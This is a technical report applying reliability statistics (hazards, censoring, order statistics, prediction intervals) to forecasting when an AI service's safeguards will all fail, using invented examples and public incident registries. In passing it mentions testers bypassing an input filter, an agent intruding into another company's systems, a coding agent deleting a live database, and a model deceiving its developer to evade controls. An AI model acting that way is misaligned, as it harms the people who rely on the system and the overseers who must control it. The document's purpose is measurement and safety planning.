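# Predicting an AI system's first serious failure from early incident records

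## The prediction problem and the statistics it needs

Engineers use reliability statistics to study how long things such as power transformers, machine parts and software keep working. One standard problem is to predict when a whole system will fail, given that some of its parts already have. Developers of AI systems face the same kind of problem. An AI service usually relies on several protections, and testers often break one or two of them early. The times of those breaks may help predict when the service will first do serious harm.

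Suppose a chatbot has three safeguards: an input filter that blocks requests that look dangerous, a model trained to refuse such requests, and an output filter that checks each answer before it reaches the user. Testers attack the service and log the hours they spend. After 20 hours, one of them finds a phrasing that reliably gets past the input filter, but the other two safeguards still hold. The prediction problem is to estimate from this record when something seriously harmful will get through all three.

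Each safeguard here is a component, a part whose own failure time someone can record. The serious failure is the event to predict, and the developers define it in advance by a threshold of severity, such as an answer that gives real help in building a weapon. Exposure is the amount of use over which they count failures. For this service it is hours of attack; for other systems it might be queries, task-hours or miles. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose a broken safeguard stays broken and the serious failure happens when the third one breaks. All figures for this service are invented.

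### How long one component lasts

The reliability function, R(t), is the probability that a component is still working at time t. If 61 of every 100 filters of a given type would survive 50 hours of attack, then R(50) = 0.61.

The hazard is the rate of failure at a given moment among the components that have not yet failed. If 600 of 1,000 filters are still working at hour 50 and 6 of them fail in the next hour, the hazard is 6 in 600, or about 0.01 per hour. The hazard can also be defined when time moves in steps. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of how AI agents come to assist with illicit tasks, counts time in attack strategies, and its hazard is the probability that the next strategy succeeds given that the agent has resisted all the earlier ones.

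A hazard can rise with age, as it does for parts that wear out, or it can fall. Either is plausible for a safeguard. The hazard would rise if attackers learned from their failures and fall if they tried their best ideas first. In the simplest case, the hazard is constant and lifetimes follow an exponential distribution. With a constant hazard of 0.01 per hour, the reliability function is R(t) = e^(−t/100) and the mean lifetime is 100 hours. R is then 0.61 at 50 hours, 0.37 at 100 hours and 0.14 at 200 hours.

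The exponential distribution is memoryless, meaning that a filter's chance of surviving a further period doesn't depend on how long it has already survived. A filter that has survived 100 hours has a R(150)/R(100) = 0.223/0.368 = 0.61 chance of surviving another 50, the same as a new filter's chance of surviving its first 50. This simplifies calculation but arguably overestimates how long real safeguards will last, since it implies that attackers learn nothing from 100 hours of failed attacks.

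### Failures in order

The r-th order statistic of a group of failure times is the r-th smallest time. If the three safeguards break at hours 20, 190 and 75, the order statistics are 20, 75 and 190. The time of the serious failure in the example is the third order statistic, and the testers have observed the first.

A quantile is the time by which a stated share of components or systems will have failed. The 50% quantile is the median. For a single filter with the distribution above, the median is 69 hours, because R(69) is about one half. A conditional quantile is a quantile recalculated given what has already happened. In the example, two safeguards remain at hour 20, and because the exponential distribution is memoryless, both are as good as new. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail within a further s hours is (1 − e^(−s/100))². Setting this equal to 0.5 gives s =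 123, so the median time of serious failure is hour 143. The same calculation gives the other quantiles. Before any safeguard has failed, the exponent is 3 instead of 2, which gives the middle column below.

| Share of such services that will have failed seriously | Hour, as forecast before any failure | Hour, as forecast after one safeguard breaks at hour 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46 | 45 |
| 25% | 99 | 89 |
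| 50% | 158 | 143 |
| 75% | 239 | 221 |
| 95% | 408 | 388 |

The two forecasts are surprisingly close. Losing the input filter at hour 20 brings the median forward by only 15 hours, because the calculation treated the distribution as known and something had to fail first. If the filter had lasted until hour 90, every figure in the last column would be 70 hours later. Quantile regression finds how a conditional quantile changes with a predictor, here the time of the first failure. Statisticians do this either from a known distribution, as above, or by fitting a curve to data. An early failure changes the forecast much more when the distribution is unknown and the failure is the main evidence about it.

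Data on failure times are usually incomplete because observation stops before every component has failed. Statisticians call this censoring. They know only that the remaining components lasted at least until a certain time. Suppose engineers attack ten copies of the input filter and stop at the third failure, with failures at hours 8, 20 and 35. Averaging those three times gives a mean lifetime of 21 hours, which is far too low because the other seven filters lasted at least 35 hours. For an exponential distribution, the standard estimate of the mean is the total hours on test divided by the number of failures. The total is 8 + 20 + 35 + (7 × 35) = 308 hours, so the estimated mean is about 103 hours.

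Tests of language models often produce censored data. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) records the step at which an agent first makes a claim that ends the episode, and treats agents that have made none by step 20 as censored there. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) follows conversations under adversarial pressure until the model contradicts itself. Median survival was 4.2 rounds for the quarter of conversations that had drifted furthest and about 8 rounds for the low-risk group. The test stopped there, so the low-risk group's true median may well be higher.

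### Two kinds of interval

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain one future observation with a stated probability. Its endpoints are quantiles. In the table, 90% of services that lose a safeguard at hour 20 will fail seriously between hours 45 and 388. A confidence interval instead estimates a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the mean lifetime of all filters of this type.

More data narrows the estimate of the mean failure time much more than it narrows the prediction for the next failure. Suppose engineers have timed 100 filter failures, averaging 100 hours. The 90% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 85 to 119 hours, and with 10,000 failures it would shrink to between 98 and 102. But the next filter would still have a 90% probability of failing between 5 and 300 hours, because filters of the same type vary that widely in how long they last. Anyone planning for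 a particular deployment needs this wider range. With 100 failures on record, quoting the confidence interval instead would make the forecast look nearly nine times as precise as it is.

The check on a prediction interval is its coverage, which is how often intervals built the same way contain the value being predicted. A 90% interval should miss one time in ten. If it misses more often, something in its construction is wrong, most commonly an assumption about the distribution or an estimate treated as exact.

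### From life tests to whole systems

The method comes from life testing. Manufacturers test n items and, because waiting for the last one to fail could take years, stop after the first few failures and predict the rest. *Prediction intervals for load-sharing systems in accelerated life testing* (Leckey, Müller and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual procedure, which predicts a later order statistic from an earlier one and assumes that the components fail independently with one common distribution. This assumption gives a general result, that the ratio of the reliability function at the later failure to its value at the earlier one follows a beta distribution.

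A related problem is to forecast how many more units in a fleet will fail by a given date. *Prediction of Future Failures for Heterogeneous Reliability Field Data* (2020) describes the calculation for a group in which r units have already failed. Each survivor has the same conditional probability of failing in the coming period, so the number of further failures follows a binomial distribution. In the example of the ten filters above, with a mean lifetime of 100 hours, each of the seven survivors has a 39% chance of failing in the next 50 hours, so the engineers should expect between two and three more failures. *Prediction of remaining life of power transformers* (2009) made forecasts of this kind for a real population of transformers, with prediction intervals for the cumulative number of failures. An AI developer with many separate deployments of one model would be in a comparable position,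 with each deployment corresponding to a transformer.

For the chatbot with three safeguards, the aim is to predict when the whole system will fail, rather than when the next component will. Navarro, Arriaza and Suárez-Llorens (2024) extended the method to such predictions in *Predicting failure times of coherent systems*. A system is coherent if every component matters and repairing a component never makes the system worse. Their theory gives the distribution of such a system's failure time, and therefore its quantiles, from the early failures of its components. It covers both independent and dependent components, but assumes that they all share one distribution and that nobody repairs the system. Two of their worked examples have three components in parallel, like the chatbot's safeguards, so the system fails only when the last component does.

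*Predicting future failures in generalized order statistics and related models* (2024) extends the quantile-regression predictions to a wider family of ordered data. *Nonparametric predictive inference for failure times of systems with exchangeable components*, by Coolen and Al-nefaiee, uses a system's signature, which lists the probabilities that the system fails at the first component failure, at the second, and so on. The chatbot's signature is (0, 0, 1).

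### What the forecast assumes

The interval from hour 45 to hour 388 follows mathematically from the premises below. Whether those premises hold for an AI system is an empirical question, and small changes to the example show how much the interval depends on each one.

1. *The developers have fixed what counts as a serious failure and which clock times it.* The 143 hours in the example are hours of attack by testers. They do not mean six days after launch, since an hour of ordinary use may put far less strain on a filter, and an hour with a million users may put far more.

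2. *They know the system's structure*, that is, which combinations of component failures bring it down. Suppose that the output filter checks prose but lets computer code through. Harmful code then needs only the model's refusal to fail, and the median falls from hour 143 to hour 89.

3. *The components share one distribution of failure times.* Components like this are homogeneous, and they need not be independent. A filter and a trained habit of refusal are different kinds of thing, so the premise is doubtful from the start. If the output filter had a mean lifetime of 1,000 hours instead of 100, the median would move to about hour 714.

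4. *They know how the failures depend on one another.* Statisticians describe this with a copula, a function that holds the dependence between failure times separately from each component's own distribution. The extreme case is a single trick that defeats all three safeguards together, and then the serious failure comes at hour 20, along with the first. Dependence can also build up gradually. Leckey and colleagues studied concrete beams held by 35 tension wires, where each wire that snaps adds load to those that remain.

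5. *They can estimate the distribution.* If the break at hour 20 were the only evidence, and the distribution were exponential, the best estimate of the mean lifetime would be 60 hours (three safeguards on test for 20 hours each, and one failure). Its 90% confidence interval would run from 20 hours to 1,170.

6. *Conditions stay the same between the early failures and the later one.* Developers patch filters and retrain models, often because something has just broken. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, treat evidence about an AI system's reliability as expiring when the model, the documents it draws on or its tools change.

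Each premise needs its own test against evidence from AI systems, and the sections that follow take them one at a time.

### Work on AI failure times so far

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an application of the full method to AI incident records, though researchers have applied several parts of it. The studies of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and of long conversations use hazards and censoring to time the first failure of a single agent or dialogue, and they compare risk between conditions such as the language of the attack. They do not forecast a system's failure from the earlier failures of its safeguards. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) models how errors spread between connected parts, but it uses recurring errors generated by a simulator rather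 than real incident records. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) comes closest to stating an aim of predicting when an AI agent system will fail. It proposes to output a full distribution of time to failure, but labels its own survival curves as hypothesis.

The closest finished work is *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* by Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025). They ask how many answers a language model will give to a fixed prompt before one of them is unsafe. If each answer independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being unsafe, there is a 10% chance that an unsafe one appears in the first 105,000 or so. A test that draws ten answers per prompt will therefore stop before seeing an unsafe answer for nearly every prompt, leaving those counts censored. Their method fits a quantile regression to the censored counts,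 then corrects the result using a separate set of prompts. This gives a lower bound with guaranteed coverage, up to a small margin that shrinks as the correction set grows. But the method predicts from the text of the prompt and has no input for a safeguard that has already broken, so it could not use the testers' discovery at hour 20.

The main obstacle is probably data, since the theory for systems has existed since 2024 and the theory for groups for much longer. In a review of the data available to reliability engineers, Pan and colleagues conclude that published accounts of AI incidents are useful for sorting failures by cause but cannot be used to estimate failure rates, because they leave out exposure. A report that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, for example, does not usually include how many conversations went well beforehand. Self-driving cars are a partial exception. A public repository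 records 479 occasions on which cars from four companies left autonomous mode during tests on California's public roads between December 2017 and November 2019, along with the miles they drove. Pan and colleagues found no comparable field log for AI agents that use software tools.

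## What counts as a serious failure, and what clock it is timed on

A forecast of 143 hours to the first serious failure is useful only if readers know what counts as a serious failure and which hours to count. Developers have to define both before the incidents come in, because choosing the definitions afterward can move the predicted date a long way even if the statistical method stays the same.

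### Failure, conditions and evidence

Pan and colleagues describe a "reliability triangle" consisting of a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. They consider a reliability claim valid only when it has all three.

Their definition of failure covers both how a system works and what it produces. An agent that gets the right answer by reading files it had no permission to open has failed. An agent that notices a gap in its reasoning and passes the case to a person has done its job. Some failures can't be attributed to a single component. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No component appears broken when examined alone, so a forecast based on component failures would have had no early event to use.

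The operating conditions include the intended users, the inputs they send, the tools the system relies on, and the amount of drift and attack the developers expect. Evidence comes from tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and it counts only while those conditions stay materially the same.

For the chatbot with three safeguards, a full statement might define the failure as an answer that two weapons specialists agree would materially help someone build a weapon. The conditions would be text conversations between the general public and one named version of the model and its filters. The evidence would be a log of every conversation since launch, with a running count of queries. By this definition, the testers didn't cause a serious failure when they broke one safeguard at hour 20, because the other two held.

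### Where to set the threshold

Legislators have written two thresholds that a forecaster could borrow. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This is the current wording, from the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, points out that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined. Two analysts with the same log could therefore disagree about which event was the first serious one.

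The definition also covers very different kinds of events, and the most common kind dominates any forecast. Suppose a system that ranks emergency calls discriminates unlawfully once in 10 million queries, on average, and contributes to a death once in a billion. The median wait for the first serious incident is about 7 million queries, and that incident has a 99% chance of being discrimination. The median wait for the first death is 693 million queries, so a forecast of deaths has to count only deaths as serious incidents.

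The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, mostly counts a failure as a "critical safety incident" only after it has caused harm. The law has been in force since January 2026 and covers frontier models, which are the models that take the most computing power to train. It lists four kinds of incident. Two are interference with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control of a model, and both count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The fourth, which doesn't require harm, is a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that "catastrophic" means death or serious injury to more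 than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that result in harm. This makes those categories less useful for prediction, because they leave out early events that a forecaster would want recorded, such as a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone.

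What counts as a serious failure depends heavily on the wording of the definition, as an incident in July 2026 showed. An agent under evaluation at OpenAI intruded into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the AI Act made this incident reportable but may not cover future ones. California's definition would exclude a similar intrusion if nobody were hurt, unless it met the test for deception.

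Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, has applied since 2 August 2026. But an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules that settle which systems are high-risk. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the change. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so Article 73 will probably produce few reports before the end of 2027. Providers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as carrying systemic risk have a separate duty to track and report serious incidents "without undue delay". *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, sets out this duty, and the chapter containing it has applied since August 2025.

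Companies also have their own severity scales, which may measure something different. Microsoft's engineers grade incidents from 0, the most critical, to 4. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers the 156 incidents at grades 2 and 2.5 that affected the company's language-model service between April and June 2025. Grade 2.5 means the same impact as grade 2, except that engineers resolved the problem during business hours. About three quarters of the incidents showed up as a general server error, so users got no answer. A model that gave out weapon instructions while the service ran normally would probably not have registered on this scale.

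A threshold can also apply to a rate. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, proposes a failure budget in which a critical failure counts as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. A use such as credit decisions is allowed a weighted total of 1 per 1,000 requests, so at 100,000 requests a month the budget would permit 33 critical failures. (Bajaj's worked example puts one critical and one high-severity failure in such a month at 50% of the budget, but the formula gives 5%.) Such a budget could help a manager see that a service is getting worse, but it doesn't identify the first serious failure, which is the event to be forecast.

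The remaining choice is whether a failure must cause harm to count as serious. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates realized harm from demonstrated capability. In July 2025, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a change freeze, which the paper classifies as realized harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on it. The paper classifies this as demonstrated capability because there was no documented harm to customers. Either choice is defensible, but the definition of a serious failure has to suit the early failures used to predict it. If a successful demonstration already counts as serious, a chatbot's testers will often produce the serious failure before launch.

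### Choosing a clock

Calendar days are easy to record and are the unit users and regulators care about, but the amount of use can vary from day to day. Queries are a better measure for a chatbot that handles each request separately. They work badly for agents, because one query may take two seconds and the next may start a job that runs overnight. For agents, task-hours or calls to software tools track the opportunities for failure more closely. If 100 agents work side by side for an hour, that counts as 100 task-hours.

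Counting conversation turns suits failures that build up under pressure, like the self-contradictions in *Time-To-Inconsistency*. That clock restarts with every conversation, so a forecast in turns has to be combined with a count of conversations to cover a whole service. Davidov and colleagues use a narrower clock, the number of answers to one fixed prompt. Miles are the natural unit for vehicles. In the California test records that Pan and colleagues analysed, Waymo's cars left autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58, but Waymo's rate per mile was about a seventh of Zoox's.

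The choice of clock can change a forecast by months. Suppose serious failures occur at a constant rate of one per 100 million queries. The number of queries before the first failure then follows the exponential distribution from the chatbot example, with a mean of 100 million queries instead of 100 hours. The 90% prediction interval runs from −ln(0.95) × 100 million, or about 5 million queries, to −ln(0.05) × 100 million, or about 300 million.

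Converting queries into dates also requires knowing the number of queries per day. At a steady million a day, the total after t days is t million. If use starts at a million a day and doubles every 30 days, the total is 43.3 × (2^(t/30) − 1) million, where 43.3 is 30 divided by ln 2. Setting either total equal to a quantile and solving for t gives the day on which that quantile falls.

| Share of such services that will have failed seriously | Queries | Day, with steady use | Day, with use doubling every 30 days |
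|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 million | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 69 million | 69 | 41 |
| 95% | 300 million | 300 | 90 |

Growth leaves the early end of the interval unchanged and makes the late end seven months earlier. By day 90 the growing service handles 8 million queries a day, so its risk of failing on a given day has risen from 1% to about 8%, even though the risk per query hasn't changed. An analyst who had only the dates of failures at many such services would see the hazard rise and might well conclude that the safeguards were deteriorating.

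The same conversion works for hours of attack, but with much less certainty. Suppose testers make 200 harmful requests an hour, and one ordinary query in 100,000 is a comparable attempt. An hour of testing then corresponds to 20 million queries, or 20 days of steady use, and the median of 143 hours becomes nearly eight years. If one query in 10,000 is such an attempt, the median becomes about nine months. Developers seldom know that share to within a factor of ten. They also have to assume that ordinary attackers are as skilled as the testers, though most are probably less skilled and a few more so.

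### What public incident records leave out

For the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of public source, from security advisories to court records, and found 602 candidate events involving AI agents. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events that came to light between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation. A second reviewer checked every record but could see the first reviewer's labels.

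They say that nobody should use the registry to estimate failure rates. It samples what people disclose and does not count the systems in use or the tasks those systems completed. A malware campaign is one record however many victims it had, and disclosure dates vary in precision. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not describe how the safeguards performed, which is the information this report's method would most need.

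The records also come from routes that have little in common:

| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker involved | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported by its finder | 199 | 2 |
| Demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 184 records (38%) involve realized harm. That share depends mostly on how many researchers were publishing vulnerabilities during the period, so it is not the chance that a failure does damage.

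Bajaj's study measures a different gap, the time between a failure and its discovery. It covers 36 incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, company reports and the press, plus 14 synthetic ones that it leaves out of its main figures. Bajaj classed 19 of the 36 as silent, meaning no alert went off and people learned of the failure through an audit, manual review or user complaint. The median time to detection was 2 hours for infrastructure failures, 72 hours for safety and compliance failures, and 720 hours (30 days) for failures in the evaluation tools themselves.

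The sample is small and leans towards cases bad enough to reach a court or regulator. It also includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which few people would call AI. The 53% is therefore weak evidence about AI failures in general. Ranganathan and colleagues report that monitoring caught about 74% of the Microsoft incidents automatically, but those were mostly crashes and timeouts, which naturally set off alarms. The two results are compatible because harmful answers in fluent prose are harder to notice than crashes and can continue for weeks. The serious failures that matter most to AI developers are usually harmful answers of this kind.

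### How the gaps move a predicted date

Late detection makes a system look safer than it is. Suppose the growing service from the example above first fails on day 41, after 69 million queries, but nobody notices for 30 days. Developers who log the date of discovery will record the failure at 182 million queries. They will underestimate the failure rate by a factor of 2.6 and expect the next failure too late. The same delay would matter less with steady use, because the count would have grown only from 69 million to 99 million.

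A delay also weakens the evidence from a clean record. On day 60 the growing service has handled 130 million queries. If failures take 30 days to surface, only those among the first 43 million queries have had time to do so, and the developers should base their estimate on those queries alone. Bajaj's medians probably understate the true delays, because the sample excludes failures that nobody has found yet.

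Selective reporting can make the predicted date of the first failure too late or too early. If each failure has a one-in-four chance of becoming public, reported failures still come at a constant rate, but at a quarter of the true one. A forecaster who estimates an interval of 5 to 300 million queries from the public record should then expect the first actual failure between about 1.3 and 75 million. Including demonstrations has the opposite effect, making the predicted date too early. Counting all 487 registry entries as harmful failures would give 2.6 times as many as the 184 in which a real party suffered a consequence.

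Selection can even create an apparent difference where there is little or none. In the registry's records of generative systems that acted on their own account, 54% of the entries for fully autonomous agents involve realized harm, against 8% for assistants. This gap is not strong evidence that autonomy is dangerous, because the two groups' entries came from different sources. Failures or attacks in the field produced 33 of the 59 autonomous entries but only 7 of the 83 for assistants, whose entries were mostly vulnerability reports. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the whole registry so that each group had the same mix of sources, the shares were 45% and 42%.

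The third gap, missing exposure, is the most serious because it leaves even the direction of the error unknown. Suppose a public record shows that a service failed on day 20 and again on day 80 but gives no figures for use. Daily use started at a million queries, and the forecaster has to guess how it changed after that. The table's predictions for the third failure assume a constant failure rate per query, estimated from the first two failures and treated as exact.

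| Daily use after launch | Queries by day 80 | Estimated failure rate | Median date of the next failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 million | 80 million | One per 40 million | Day 108 |
| Doubles every 30 days | 232 million | One per 116 million | Day 91 |
| Halves every 30 days | 36 million | One per 18 million | None (69% chance of no further failure) |

All three forecasts are consistent with the same two dates. The growing service has the lowest failure rate per query and the earliest predicted failure. If use is falling toward zero, the third failure will most likely never happen.

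A registry that includes only the systems that failed also lacks exposure data, because it omits the time that the surviving systems ran. In the test of ten input filters, deleting the seven survivors cut the estimated mean lifetime from 103 hours to 21. A forecaster who used lifetimes from such a registry would predict failure far too early, while late detection would lead them to predict it too late. Public records have both faults, so the errors may partly cancel, but nobody could tell by how much.

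### Records that would be enough

Pan and colleagues call for logs that link each failure to the system's configuration, its exposure, the permissions it had, any human intervention, the severity of the outcome and the repair that followed. To forecast a serious failure from earlier ones, the minimum is probably this:

- the time at which each failure happened and, as a separate entry, the time at which someone found it;
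- a severity grade, under a rule written before launch;
- the running total of queries or task-hours at each failure and at the end of observation, with daily figures and projected use for turning the forecast into dates;
- the same totals for comparable deployments that have not failed;
- which safeguards broke and which held, with the version of each;
- every repair or update, with its date;
- an estimate of the share of failures that monitoring catches.

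The last item is the hardest to obtain. Reading a random sample of conversations will almost never turn up an event that occurs once in 100 million queries. Developers can plant known bad answers among the conversations their monitors check and count how many set off an alert. If the monitors catch 150 out of 200, the developers can divide the observed failure rate by 0.75 to estimate the true rate. This works only to the extent that the planted answers resemble real failures, and monitors that catch every planted answer may still miss a new kind of failure.

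Companies that run AI services already collect part of this. Ranganathan and colleagues used internal Microsoft data: timestamps, severity grades, engineers' accounts of each incident and live measurements of the service. The new reporting laws will give governments some of this information, but not what forecasters lack most, the amount of use before a failure. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), a report under SB 53 must give the nature of the incident, the date it occurred, and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. The date is useful because it separates the failure from its discovery. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, large developers must file within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

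European deadlines likewise run from when a company becomes aware of an incident. Providers generally have up to 15 days to report, but only 10 after a death and 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A silent failure can therefore go unreported for months without anyone missing a deadline. In its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the European Commission says the reports should serve as an early warning system and help authorities spot harmful patterns. A set of well-described incidents may be enough for both purposes. To estimate when the next incident will happen, the authorities would also have to ask how much each system had been used.

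## Predicting later failures from the first few in a group

The simplest forecast of this kind is for a group of similar deployments. In an invented example, 20 hospitals each run a copy of the same AI assistant and use it about equally every day. Under a rule set before launch, a copy counts as failed the first time it recommends a dangerous dose, and it then leaves the group. Three copies have failed, on days 10, 25 and 40. The developer wants to know when the fourth will fail, and has promised to withdraw the product if a fifth fails.

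The general problem is to predict the time of the s-th failure after r of n deployments have failed. Here n is 20, r is 3, and s is 4 or 5. Navarro and Buono (2022) solve this problem in *Predicting future failure times by using quantile regression*, using a result they credit to Bdair and Raqab. The result requires that the deployments fail independently and that their failure times share one distribution.

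### The beta result

The developer has observed the r-th failure, at time x, and the s-th failure, at time y, is still to come. The derivation gives the distribution of the ratio W = R(y)/R(x), where R is the reliability function.

1. Take any copy and evaluate R at the moment it fails. The result is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. For example, it is below 0.3 only if the copy outlasts the time at which R equals 0.3, and by the definition of R the chance of that is 0.3.

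2. At time x, n − r copies are still running. The chance that one of them survives to a later time t is R(t)/R(x). By the same reasoning as in step 1, if R at a survivor's eventual failure time is divided by R(x), the result is again equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The survivors' results are independent of one another.

3. The s-th failure in the whole group is the (s − r)-th among the survivors. R falls over time, so the earliest failures have the highest ratios. W is therefore the (s − r)-th largest of n − r independent random numbers between 0 and 1.

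4. For W to land at a particular value w, one of those numbers must be at w, s − r − 1 of them must be above it, and the remaining n − s must be below. Each number is above w with probability 1 − w and below it with probability w. The probability density of W is therefore proportional to (1 − w)^(s−r−1) × w^(n−s).

This is the density of a beta distribution with parameters n − s + 1 and s − r. (Navarro and Buono's proof prints the first exponent as s − r + 1, a slip that does not affect their results.)

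For the fourth hospital incident, the parameters are 17 and 1, and W is the largest of 17 random numbers. The chance that all 17 are below w is w^17, so the median of W is 0.5^(1/17), or 0.960. The fourth incident therefore has an even chance of happening before R has fallen 4% below its value on day 40. This holds for any distribution of failure times, as long as all the copies share it.

### From the ratio to a date

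The predicted date is the time at which R equals R(x) multiplied by a quantile of W. The median of W gives the median prediction. The 95% and 5% quantiles give a 90% prediction interval, and for the fourth incident they are 0.997 and 0.838. The higher quantile gives the earlier date because R falls with time.

For an exponential distribution with mean μ, R(y)/R(x) = e^(−(y−x)/μ). Solving for y gives

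y = x − μ × ln(q),

where q is the chosen quantile of W. The wait after x doesn't depend on x, because the exponential distribution is memoryless. Navarro and Buono prove that no other distribution of positive lifetimes has this property. If R(t) = 1/(1 + t)², for example, then y = (1 + x)/√q − 1, and the predicted wait grows in proportion to 1 + x. This is a Pareto distribution, in which the hazard falls with age and a few copies last a very long time.

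This calculation doesn't use days 10 and 25. On day 40 the developer knows that 17 copies are running and that each has lasted 40 days. Because the copies are independent, the dates on which the others failed add no information about these 17. Statisticians call this the Markov property. It holds only if R is already known and, as a later section explains, the failures don't depend on one another.

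### Total time on test

In practice the developer doesn't know μ and has to estimate it from the same three incidents. Under an exponential distribution, a copy that failed on day t contributes a factor of (1/μ)e^(−t/μ) to the probability of the record, and a copy still running on day 40 contributes e^(−40/μ). Multiplying all 20 factors gives (1/μ³)e^(−S/μ), where

S = 10 + 25 + 40 + (17 × 40) = 755 days.

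S is the total time on test, as in the example of the ten input filters. The record is most probable when μ is S/r, which is 755/3, or about 252 days.

Pooling time across units is common outside AI. The National Academies describe it for US defence testing, where the number of failures in a total test time T follows a Poisson distribution with mean T/μ. *Practical Bayesian Analysis for Failure Time Data Best Practice*, from the US Air Force's graduate school (AFIT), says the same method works for miles between failures.

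With the estimated mean in place of μ, the predictions for the fourth incident are:

- 5% quantile: 40 − 252 × ln(0.997), or about day 41
- median: 40 − 252 × ln(0.960), or about day 50
- 95% quantile: 40 − 252 × ln(0.838), or about day 84

The interval from day 41 to day 84 is too narrow because it is calculated as if the mean estimated from three incidents were the true mean. The correction for this belongs with the other problems that come from not knowing the distribution.

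Asgharzadeh, Marchand and Saadati Nik (2024), in *Bayesian prediction regions and density estimation with type-2 censored data*, use the fact that S is sufficient, meaning that it contains all the information in the record about an exponential mean. Suppose the three incidents had come on days 38, 39 and 40. Most engineers would suspect that something had changed that week. But S would be 797 days instead of 755, the estimated mean would rise to 266 days, and the end of the interval would move from day 84 to day 87. The formula gives a slightly more favourable forecast for three incidents in a row after 37 quiet days than for incidents spread over the whole period, so a developer should look at the pattern of dates before using S.

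The forecast also changes as time passes without another incident. By day 55, with no fourth incident, the 17 survivors have added 255 days to the total. The estimated mean is now 1,010/3, or 337 days, and the interval runs from day 56 to day 114. The beta result still applies, with R on day 55 replacing R at the last failure. Engineers usually have to forecast from a calendar date like this. *Predicting the Number of Future Events* (2020) describes a fleet of machines with 6 failures of a bearing part and 1,697 units still in service when the data were frozen.

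Three incidents are very few for estimating a mean. Navarro and Buono test their method on the recorded lifetimes of 20 electronic components. The estimated mean lifetime, in the data set's units, was 0.60 after the first failure and 1.37 after the third. It stayed between 2.2 and 2.8 from the fifth failure to the twelfth, while the mean of all 20 lifetimes was 1.94. *Predicting future failures in generalized order statistics and related models* likewise found that predictions using an estimated mean were very poor after only a few failures but later became comparable with those using a known mean.

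### How intervals widen

The further ahead the forecast looks, the less precise it gets. These are the hospital forecasts as of day 40, again treating 252 days as the true mean:

| Incident | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile | Length of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | Day 41 | Day 50 | Day 84 | 44 days |
| 5th | Day 45 | Day 66 | Day 112 | 67 days |
| 12th | Day 134 | Day 214 | Day 334 | 200 days |
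| 20th | Day 499 | Day 850 | Day 1,501 | 1,002 days |

The developer who has promised to withdraw the product at the fifth incident should expect to do so between day 45 and day 112, which is probably precise enough for planning. The interval for the last incident spans 1,002 days, so it is much less useful.

The gaps between failures explain the difference. Asgharzadeh and colleagues show that, for exponential lifetimes, the gaps are independent and each has a mean of μ divided by the number of copies still running. The average gap therefore grows from 15 days with 17 copies running to 252 days with one. An exponential gap varies about as much as its mean, so most of the uncertainty comes from the last few gaps. The final gap alone accounts for 63% of the variance in the time of the 20th incident. This matters for systems like the chatbot with three safeguards, which fails seriously only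 when the last safeguard breaks.

Navarro and Buono illustrate the same effect with a simulated sample of 20 lifetimes from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. They stop at the 12th failure, at time 1.54, and predict the rest using the true mean:

| Failure | Median prediction | 90% interval | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13th | 1.63 | 1.55 to 1.92 | 1.71 |
| 14th | 1.77 | 1.59 to 2.18 | 2.23 |
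| 20th | 4.03 | 2.71 to 6.60 | 7.69 |

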